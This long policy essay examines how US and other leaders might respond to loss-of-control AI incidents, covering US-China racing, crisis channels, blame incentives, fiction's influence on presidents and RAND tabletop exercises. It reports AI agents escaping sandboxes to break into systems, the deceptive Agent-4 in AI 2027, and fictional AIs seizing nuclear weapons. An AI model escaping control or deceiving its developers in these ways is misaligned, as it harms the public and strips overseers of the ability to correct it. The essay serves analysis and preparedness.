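Whatever the president's motives, his known views affect what officials tell him. Garcia said there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president", and former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more about safety but didn't want to cross him. In an emergency, such officials might soften a warning or hold it back until they were certain.

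### Would restraint hand the race to China?

Axios describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit if everyone slowed down but a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Countries face the same problem. The example below uses invented numbers to show when the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the United States gains 80 points by getting ahead of China, loses 80 by falling behind, and loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. If one country slows down, the risk of catastrophe falls to six-tenths of what it would be if both raced. If both slow down, it falls to a tenth of that level. The table shows the average result for the United States at three levels of risk.

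| | 10% risk if both race | 18% risk if both race | 30% risk if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | −100 | −180 | −300 |
| Only China slows down | +20 | −28 | −100 |
| Only the United States slows down | −140 | −188 | −260 |
| Both slow down | −10 | −18 | −30 |

At 10%, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China reasons the same way, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and end up with −100 when they could have had −10. At 18%, the United States should do whatever it expects China to do, so a reliable way to check what China is doing would be extremely valuable. At 30%, it should slow down even if China doesn't, because the lead isn't worth the added risk of catastrophe.

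Trump and his critics could agree about China's intentions and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about the risk from AI. Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%, though nobody can check such an estimate.

The best case for Trump's position is that an American slowdown would probably leave much of the danger in place. Chinese companies would continue, and people could still download and misuse open-weight models. The country with the best models can also use them to find and fix its own security flaws before an attacker finds them. A lead may even make diplomacy easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more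 room to approve talks with China. And if the warnings turn out to be exaggerated, the United States would have given up growth and military strength for nothing by slowing down.

One argument against him is that beating China would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal, because American companies were running the agents responsible. A longer lead could make such accidents worse by putting more capable agents into equally weak sandboxes. If the United States is well ahead, it can also use part of its lead to improve safety. With a 12-month lead, it could delay its models by two months for testing and still be 10 months ahead.

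Sanger and Volz contrast Trump's attitude with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cheney thought the government had to act on even a remote chance that al-Qaeda might get a nuclear weapon. By that standard, the government would have to take drastic action in response to Hubinger's 10% estimate. But the doctrine doesn't help much in choosing between dangers, because there is surely also more than a 1% chance that China would misuse a lead in AI. Many people also blame this kind of reasoning for the invasion of Iraq.

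Trump's argument is fairly strong against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against requiring developers to report incidents or giving officials a way to isolate a compromised data centre, since neither would slow American companies much. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026 and resumed it once they had new safeguards. The chance that China might catch up would be a poor reason for a president to refuse to stop a dangerous agent for a week, since such a short delay would not amount to defeat.

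### The incident channel with China

A channel to Beijing could make the rivalry less dangerous during an incident, and American officials who played through the Robot Insurgency scenario wanted one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the agreement defined an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

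The researcher Christopher LaRoche has said it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that an attack was not deliberate if American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure. A phone call alone wouldn't do much, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. Washington could also offer evidence that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give up, such as the agent's logs and the addresses it was using, and could visibly shut the agent down. Both governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence to share, since American officials would hesitate to show a rival how an advanced model works.

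China might also stop answering. It suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023 but rarely used the line, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI incident that looked like an attack would probably come at a time of tension, when one side might again cut contact to show its anger. Using the line regularly in calmer times could help, because staff who exchanged minor reports every week would know each other, and a break in the reports would be a warning.

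The United States and China made some progress on the military side in the autumn. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. Two weeks later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the clearest description of what they included, saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would reduce the risk of automatic retaliation against the wrong country, but it wouldn't help anyone stop a civilian agent that was already loose.

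Trump had said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. The two positions are compatible if he is willing to discuss accidents and weapons but not limits on how fast companies develop AI. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Racing and cooperation in Intelligence Rising

People had been rehearsing this rivalry for years before the incidents of 2026. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and technology companies that are all trying to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what they had seen in almost 200 hours of play.

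The companies generally raced one another. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. American companies usually sided with the US government, and Chinese companies with China's. Sometimes both sides developed the most powerful AI at about the same time. When one side was clearly losing, it often used military action to stop the other from deploying its system.

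Players struggled to cooperate, and usually did so only when a government imposed cooperation, for example by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Even then, deception was common. Government policy tended to be slow and reactive, and American elections disrupted long-term plans. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators became more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning", especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

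The games started players in something like a race, and the designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that players raced and the results were alarming. The findings are also the facilitators' recollections. They are better evidence of how agreements break down once a race is under way than that countries will race. One pattern in the games resembles Coxon's complaint in 2026 that the two leading laboratories professed deep concern while still speeding ahead.

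A losing side's willingness to use force matters most in a loss-of-control incident. If China believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might see an American warning about an escaped agent as a cover story. A US president would have to consider that risk when deciding how much to reveal.

### The view from Canada

For a country that hosts few leading developers, winning the race is not an option. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a scenario workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five possible situations in 2030:

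- AI has barely improved since 2025 and is easier to control.
- AI is much more capable and mostly under its users' control, but society has become vulnerable to its failures.
- Two or more countries or companies control superintelligent systems, and may go to war.
- A single country or company controls superintelligence and could dominate the world.
- At least one superintelligent system is beyond anyone's control.

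In the last three cases, Canada's safety would depend largely on decisions in Washington, Beijing and a few companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international cooperation in all three. They want governments to stop anyone from developing human-level or superintelligent AI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. If the leading powers refuse to cooperate, they want other governments to start work on agreements that those powers could join later.

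Canada has little to lose by recommending restraint, because it has no lead of its own to give up. Trump could fairly point that out, and Canadians could reply that they would suffer from an American accident without having had a say in the risk. But Canada faces economic pressure too. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that countries which adopt AI too slowly could decline economically and militarily, so they recommend promoting reliable AI as well as limiting dangerous AI. If Canadian hospitals and banks come to depend on American models, a Canadian prime minister will find it harder to disconnect those models.

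Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest, as one of the workshop's ideas, that the leading powers consider protocols for predictable sabotage and retaliation, to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. They cite a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for a system of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI. Adopting such a system would complicate any incident, because officials who saw a laboratory's systems misbehave would have to ask whether a foreign state had sabotaged them, and Canada would have to wait for two larger countries to settle that question.

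The report is only a partial guide to what Canada's government thinks, because CIGI's programme exists to promote international governance of AI and the report may not reflect the views of everyone who attended.

### When the economy depends on AI

An economy can depend on AI services, as when a hospital uses an agent to book appointments, and on investment in AI, which supports share prices and construction jobs. Shutting down an AI system does real harm when it interrupts services people rely on. The harm from lost investment is harder to judge, because a fall in share prices is visible within minutes and can look much larger than the harm the shutdown does.

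Suppose that suspending a developer's agents for a week would cost $10 billion in lost work and avert half of a possible $2 trillion loss. The suspension would be justified if the chance of that loss were above 1%. But if announcing the suspension knocked $500 billion off the value of shares and the president counted all of it as a cost, the threshold would rise to 51%.

Counting the whole market fall would usually be a mistake. Prices would partly recover if the alarm proved false. If investors sold because they had learned that the company's agents were dangerous, the danger caused that part of the loss, and hiding the danger would only postpone it. But the president couldn't ignore the market entirely, because companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might default, and ordinary people would lose jobs and savings.

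Markets reacted to the prospect of restrictions after the midterm elections. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that Japan's main share index fell more than 4% the next day and the data-centre company CoreWeave fell about 9%, though Nvidia lost only 1.5%. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. One day's prices are weak evidence, especially since Goldman's index of AI shares had already fallen 15% in October. Still, a president considering an emergency order would know that it could cause a bigger drop.

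The pressure to keep AI systems running grows with the investment in them. A government that waits until the systems are more dangerous before preparing to isolate them will also find them more expensive to switch off. But a serious accident could destroy that investment. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that Americans turned against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, so even a leader who cares mainly about the AI industry has a reason to prevent its first disaster.

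### Why leaders fear blame

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He thought this was sensible because voters react more strongly to losses than to equally large gains. The strategies he listed include keeping an awkward question off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, and finding a scapegoat.

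Shutting down an AI agent is a particularly thankless decision, because voters can't see a disaster that didn't happen. If the shutdown works, they see the following:

| | The government shuts the agent down | The government waits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was dangerous | An expensive shutdown and no catastrophe | A catastrophe |
| The agent was harmless | An expensive shutdown and no catastrophe | Nothing unusual |

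The public cannot tell whether shutting down an agent prevented a disaster or was a response to a false alarm. Leaders are therefore sure to face complaints if they shut it down, whereas waiting leads to complaints only if the danger was real.

Suppose a leader would lose 10 points of support from complaints about a shutdown and 100 from a catastrophe. A leader who cares only about blame will order the shutdown when the chance of a catastrophe is above 10%. If half of the blame for a catastrophe would fall on the developer, the threshold rises to 20%. If an inquiry would later prove that the leader had ignored a clear warning, the loss might double to 200 points and the threshold fall to 5%. Blame can therefore make a leader too slow to act before the first disaster and too quick to act after it, when nobody wants to be responsible for a second.

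Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found a similar problem with natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), they compared US presidential election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

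A tested backup payment system seems unlikely to win more votes than a stronger flood wall, although voters might treat AI differently because floods and hurricanes are familiar and relief often arrives as a cheque with an obvious source. Leaders who want to prepare may need reasons other than votes, or may have to make the preparations visible through public exercises.

Another of Weaver's strategies is that politicians sometimes avoid blame for a decision by giving up their power to make it. A law that required ministers to isolate an AI system under fixed conditions could be useful in this way, because it would let them tell angry businesses that they had no choice.

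### What the midterm elections changed

American voters punished some politicians over AI in November, but mainly over data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a major or crucial influence on their vote for Congress. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative, International Business Times reports. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

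Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost at that point had records favourable to the AI industry. This is weak evidence that supporting AI lost them their seats, because Republicans in Congress generally supported data centres and the party was also losing for other reasons, including the cost of living and Trump's unpopularity. To show that it did, Newsweek would need to compare them with similar Republicans who had been sceptical of AI.

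The result fits Weaver's argument that voters punish losses they can see. Data centres are visible and may raise local electricity bills, whereas a loss of control was still hypothetical for most people. A politician could reasonably conclude from the campaign that opposing data centres wins elections, without learning how voters would judge an emergency shutdown.

The new Congress will still change who gets blamed. Its committees will be able to demand documents and question officials in public, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas there will be. If a president ignored a warning in 2027, the public would be more likely to find out. That makes waiting riskier for him, but it could also lead officials to put less in writing, leaving the next decision-maker with a poorer record.

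Concern about blame could also distort the search for a cause. Trump would have a reason to hope that criminals or China were responsible for an attack, because that would support his arguments about law enforcement and foreign rivals. If an American company's AI agent had acted on its own, his critics would say he had been warned. Officials who knew this might look harder for evidence implicating criminals or China, while Democrats would be tempted to favor the explanation that the agent had acted on its own. Publishing the evidence, or letting investigators from outside the administration examine it, would make either bias easier to detect.

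### How AI companies plan for the backlash

The companies expect to be blamed as well. In October, Axios reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. According to the report, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), they think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

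The planning focuses on educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. They assume Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI and then run into difficulties, including the economy's dependence on the industry and the number of open-weight models already in circulation. *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* (Tangermann) describes an earlier *Economist* report that executives feared an accident that would turn the public against AI, as Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

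The Axios report relies largely on unnamed insiders. Their prediction of a disaster within a year is a guess by people who have often overestimated how fast things will happen. But the companies may well be making such plans, since most large businesses prepare for scandals. The companies also have knowledge that lawmakers will need, and a badly informed Congress could pass laws that make the next incident harder to contain.

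A president would be asking the same company for technical help and political advice. Its engineers might know how to stop the agent, while its lobbyists already had a draft law that limited its liability. In the first days, a tired government without a plan would probably find the company's draft attractive simply because it was ready. Officials could protect themselves by drafting their own emergency measures beforehand and by dealing with the company's engineers separately from its lobbyists.

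## What leaders take from fiction

Most leaders probably got their first idea of an uncontrolled AI from a film or novel rather than a briefing. Journalists and historians have linked at least four presidential decisions to something the president had recently watched or read. If those links are real, fiction could also affect what a leader expects an AI to do in an emergency and which responses come to mind.

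### Four presidents and their films

A film caused a decision if, without the film, the government would have decided differently or not at all. A film may instead have only drawn a president's attention to something officials were already preparing, which could speed up their work or bring in money for it without changing much of its content. The table grades the evidence for both kinds of influence.

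| President and work | Decision linked to it | Evidence that the president reacted | Evidence that the work changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, *WarGames* (seen June 1983) | Directive on computer security, September 1984 | Strong | Moderate: it probably raised the priority |
| Reagan, *The Day After* (seen October 1983) | Softer line towards the Soviet Union, from January 1984 | Very strong | Weak |
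| Clinton, *The Cobra Event* (read by April 1998) | More money for defence against bioterrorism, 1998 | Strong | Moderate: it prompted a briefing |
| Biden, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (seen 2023) | Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Moderate | Very weak |

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, according to MEL Magazine, he described the plot to a White House meeting of cabinet members and congressmen. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that Vessey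 answered a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

The story comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. The many articles that retell it mostly rely on him, so they aren't independent evidence. Government papers partly support him. A CIA note of 7 September 1983 is attached to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). It records that a small group had begun rewriting a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after the screening. The new draft also covered computers, which the note's writer thought changed the policy's scope significantly.

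The timing fits Kaplan's account, but neither the note nor the draft mentions the film, and officials often rewrite six-year-old policies without such a prompt. Notes from the CIA (1984) show that they were still revising this one in February. The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), justified the change on the grounds that computers and telecommunications were merging, which was true regardless of the film. The film most likely made the subject a higher priority, and it may have encouraged officials to add computers.

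*WarGames* also carried an expert's warning to the president. Its screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had been writing about computers' vulnerability to intruders since 1967. Reagan's question and his directive were about intruders, but another part of the film is closer to a loss of control. The armed forces have replaced their missile crews with a computer, which can't distinguish a real war from a game and keeps trying to win. The Washington Times (2018) reports that the film weighed on Reagan's mind and links his fear of an accidental launch to his support for missile defence, but he had announced that programme in March 1983, before the film came out.

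The television film *The Day After* shows a nuclear war destroying Lawrence, Kansas. On 10 October 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed" (*Diary Entry*). Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. In January 1984, Reagan gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

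But the diary doesn't show Reagan changing his mind. He concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure a nuclear war never happened. On 18 November he wrote that his administration would present the film as a reason to keep doing what it was doing. Gizmodo therefore reads the diary as evidence that the film confirmed his existing policy. Reagan also wrote that the defence secretary and Vessey briefed him that day on the plan for a nuclear war, which could have been sobering in itself.

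Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before he saw the film. Official records confirm his "deep loathing" of them, as War on the Rocks notes, and in March 1983 he had already spoken of making them obsolete. The later disarmament treaties also needed a willing Soviet leader. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* describes a long-running dispute over whether the American military build-up produced the treaties. Mikhail Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that it did. With so many other influences, nobody can say how much the film contributed.

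In Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event*, a terrorist attacks New York with an engineered virus. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time, wrote that Bill Clinton met scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of" reading the novel, and that their briefing impressed him. The government then planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on defences against bioterrorism. *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), in MIT Technology Review, called the plan an exaggerated response to a work of fiction.

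Clinton had already signed a directive covering biological and chemical terrorism in June 1995, three months after a cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, so Preston's novel didn't start the policy. The novel seems to have led to a meeting where scientists persuaded him to do more. Critics quickly showed that Preston's virus was implausible, so a story with poor science can still lead a president to ask good scientists for advice. The anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 don't make the novel's virus more plausible, because they contained a natural bacterium.

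Biden's case is the weakest. He and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched *Dead Reckoning*, in which an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Reed said afterwards only that the film added to an existing concern: if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023). The Independent reports that in the months before his executive order on AI, Biden had met his science advisers twice about AI and raised it at two cabinet meetings. On 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened, the White House announced that it was drafting the order.

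People probably still retell all four stories because the film matched the policy. Nobody has traced a directive to *Rocky III* or *Gregory's Girl*, which are also on the Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched in 1982.

### Three leaders facing an uncontrolled AI

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) opens with the US president handing control of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the American and Soviet leaders cut the link, the machines launch missiles to make them restore it.

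In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the cause of the crisis is never in doubt. The president knows which machine he is facing, where it is and what it wants, because it tells him. His main adviser is Charles Forbin, who designed the machine and had assured everyone that it was safe. Real ministers may also have to depend on a developer whose earlier judgement was wrong. The president gives in because missiles are already in the air and he has only minutes to decide. His worst decision was to give the machine control of the missiles with no way of taking it back, but he made it before the story begins, so the film doesn't show the debate over it.

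In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time and will control them all within days. Several generals and officials press President Erika Sloane, a former CIA director, to destroy other countries' arsenals first. Their plan includes sacrificing an American city. She refuses, gives the secret agent Ethan Hunt time to trap the Entity, and eventually takes the American missiles offline.

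Sloane is right to avoid a massacre she can't undo while another option remains, but the audience knows that Hunt will succeed, and a real president would have no such guarantee. Almost everything depends on the countdown, yet the film spends little time on how anyone calculated it or whether the nuclear powers could have disconnected their weapons together.

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. Researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that their most advanced model, Agent-4, is working against them. After a leak to the press, a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it or slow down. The committee knows which system is under suspicion, but the evidence is inconclusive and Agent-4 doesn't confess. Safety researchers argue for stopping, while others point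 out that a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. The outcome depends on how much weight the committee gives that lead.

The story has two endings. If the committee keeps racing, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down, researchers uncover the deception and build safer models, and the United States stays ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend the second ending, but they decided in advance that Agent-4 is deceptive. They leave out a third possibility, in which the committee slows down, finds nothing wrong and loses its lead. A real committee would have to take it seriously.

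Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a story about the dangers of racing to build AI. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Reading the story hadn't settled the matter for him, perhaps because the rivalry with China also drives its plot.

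In these stories the leader knows who the culprit is, and in the two films the culprit speaks. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise did not know at first who was attacking them, and the attacker never spoke. The warnings in 2026 were ordinary events like a software outage and an email. A leader who expects an AI to announce itself may so miss the start of an incident.

Fiction also tends to build to one decisive choice, such as whether to launch, surrender or race. A leader who sees the decision as all or nothing may overlook the no-regret actions that players in the exercise found. Films can make containment look hopeless too, as when nobody can switch Colossus off. AISI, however, ended all its test runs within an hour of its alert.

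*AI 2027* is the most similar to the exercises because its committee has to act on doubtful evidence. This may be partly because Kokotajlo and colleagues used tabletop exercises to develop it, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence that either is realistic.

### Does fiction change political attitudes?

People who campaign against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears from science fiction. ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book about these weapons, as saying he is "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate.

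Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the idea on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results in Good Authority. They asked people which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. They asked half the sample the film questions first, to bring science fiction to mind. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

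Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that the label didn't increase opposition. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

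The result for fans is less certain than the others. Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions, but not how many films people had watched over their lives. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones. The effect could also be partly chance, because it appeared only in a small group, after the whole sample had shown none.

The study is more reassuring about voters than about leaders. An average over 1,000 people can hide a large effect on a few, and a government is led by one person. Reagan was not a typical viewer, since he was a former film actor and told a room of officials the whole plot of *WarGames*.

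Fiction may also change what people think is permissible, even if it doesn't change what they expect to happen. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. Those stories were about tyrannical governments, so the result may not apply to stories about AI. If it does, such stories could make an extreme shutdown seem more acceptable to a president without any new evidence that it was necessary.

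### Stories as evidence and as rehearsal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2007 that people should not treat fiction as evidence. In Read the Sequences' *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that people who hear about advanced AI immediately bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They don't believe the films are true, but they use them like historical cases, as when someone objects that a clever AI "led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*."

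Yudkowsky's first reason is that writers choose events because they make a good story. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it would be dull to watch. Writers also can't express uncertainty as a forecaster would, by giving one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%. They have to pick one outcome and fill it with convincing details.

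Each added detail makes a story less likely. Suppose a film depends on five things: a single AI is responsible, it talks to people, it wants nuclear weapons, it keeps to a deadline, and one device can stop it. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 3%. A viewer who remembers the film as one vivid idea can easily forget how many assumptions it contains.

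Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a film determines which possibility people examine. Finding the right explanation among many usually takes more evidence than confirming it. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Singling out one of 1,024 takes ten bits, and the first nine narrow the field to two. A minister who begins by asking "Is this like *The Terminator*?" has narrowed the field without the evidence those nine bits would provide. The
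comparison also implies an enemy, when the problem might be a badly designed test. Historical analogies can mislead in the same way, but a leader can check what happened after an event such as the 1938 Munich Agreement.

During a discussion of intelligence enhancement, Yudkowsky defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by saying that the man had lost most of his hardware. He then realised his mistake, which was to argue about the character as if the man were real.

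The best defence of fiction is that leaders might otherwise never think about loss-of-control incidents. In 2017 Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed that all leaders should have to read science fiction, according to Orthia (2019). On this view, a story makes leaders imagine having to respond to an incident, and notice that there is no plan, before anyone's safety depends on having one.

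Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The As-If Machine*. They built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a future event. An AI program suggests how the event would begin and how it would affect the participant, who then writes the story and can accept or reject the suggestions. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants read a ready-made story on a related subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

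The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the ready-made ones did, by a modest but clear 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their effect on policy views varied much more. Compared with the ready-made story, they raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the change in support for science funding was too small to rule out chance. In that experiment, people who knew little about the subject changed their views more than those who knew a lot.

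Most ministers are unfamiliar with uncontrolled AI, so a personal story about it might affect them more than one about health spending. However, the study's participants were ordinary citizens who gave opinions and had no decision to make. A risk that feels close also isn't necessarily real. A vivid story about an impossible disaster might feel just as close, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) suggest using imagined futures more carefully, by putting people in controlled simulations of a future technology and measuring how they behave. The simulations might still be unrealistic, but the participants would decide how to act, instead of an author deciding for them.

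Fiction is therefore more useful for raising questions than for answering them. Reagan used *WarGames* well when he asked Vessey whether the plot was possible, because someone who knew about military computers could then check. If he had ordered new defences based on the film alone, Yudkowsky's criticism would have fully applied.

Reagan's question was good but too narrow, because he asked about the hacker and not the computer. An adviser whose minister has just watched *The Final Reckoning* could ask what the minister would do if the Entity never spoke, three other explanations for the events were equally likely, and Hunt's device didn't exist.

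## How far exercises show what real leaders would do

Players in a crisis exercise choose for themselves what to do, unlike characters in a film. But the crisis is still invented, and few players have held the office they are playing.

### How RAND turns a discussion into findings

Robot Insurgency is part of RAND's series of "Day After" exercises. Smith and colleagues describe a two-hour format in which 10 to 16 people meet with a facilitator. An expert briefs them on the crisis and answers their questions, and the facilitator asks about the group's goals, its options and the possible consequences of each. In the second turn, the expert brings more news, usually bad, and the group repeats the discussion. At the end, players review their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

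A notetaker records the questions players struggle with and the capabilities and plans they wish they had, including needs they only imply. RAND analysts who watched the session then review the notes and decide which judgements the group's choices depended on. They compare several runs of the same scenario and publish their findings.

Such a short format is easy to repeat. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is 13 or 14 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of players in the hundreds. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026.

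### Who plays, and what they risk

Few of the players in Robot Insurgency were principals, and how RAND recruited everyone may matter as much. RAND started with officials whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, then added policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people its AI experts recommended. It chose the analysts for their knowledge of the subject. Real cabinet members aren't chosen this way, so they might spend the first hour arguing about whether an AI agent could do such a thing at all, and a sceptical treasury secretary could persuade the others that it couldn't.

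Players' existing beliefs affected the policies they favoured in another RAND exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have built it already. All the players heard the same briefing, but those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

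An exercise's result therefore depends partly on who agreed to take part. For forecasting what a particular president would do, the best starting point is probably what he has already said about AI, with the exercises serving as a guide to the arguments he would hear.

RAND's format also leaves out the president's decision. The players in Robot Insurgency agree on recommendations, but nobody plays the president who would accept or reject them. Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers often disagreed with one another and with the president, and a committee's advice only partly explains what either man did.

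Nobody in an exercise can lose an election or cause a real blackout, and two hours is too short for players to become exhausted or start worrying about a later inquiry. This might make them bolder. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compares people and an AI system handling the same imaginary crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The human players kept escalating and signalling that they were ready to confront China directly, while the AI system played defensively. Real officials who could start a war might have been more careful than the human players, though one game can't show that.

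Players do seem to bring some scruples into exercises. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, cite historical research on early American war games in which the military tried replacing human players with computer models. Play became more "rational", but it also involved more use of nuclear weapons. Human players had apparently been reluctant to use them even in a game.

### What the organisers decide beforehand

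In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. This is true within the exercise because RAND wrote the scenario. A real cabinet would hear the same claim from an intelligence agency or a company that could be mistaken, and some members wouldn't believe it. An exercise that gives players the correct answer leaves out the argument over who was responsible, which might be the longest of the crisis.

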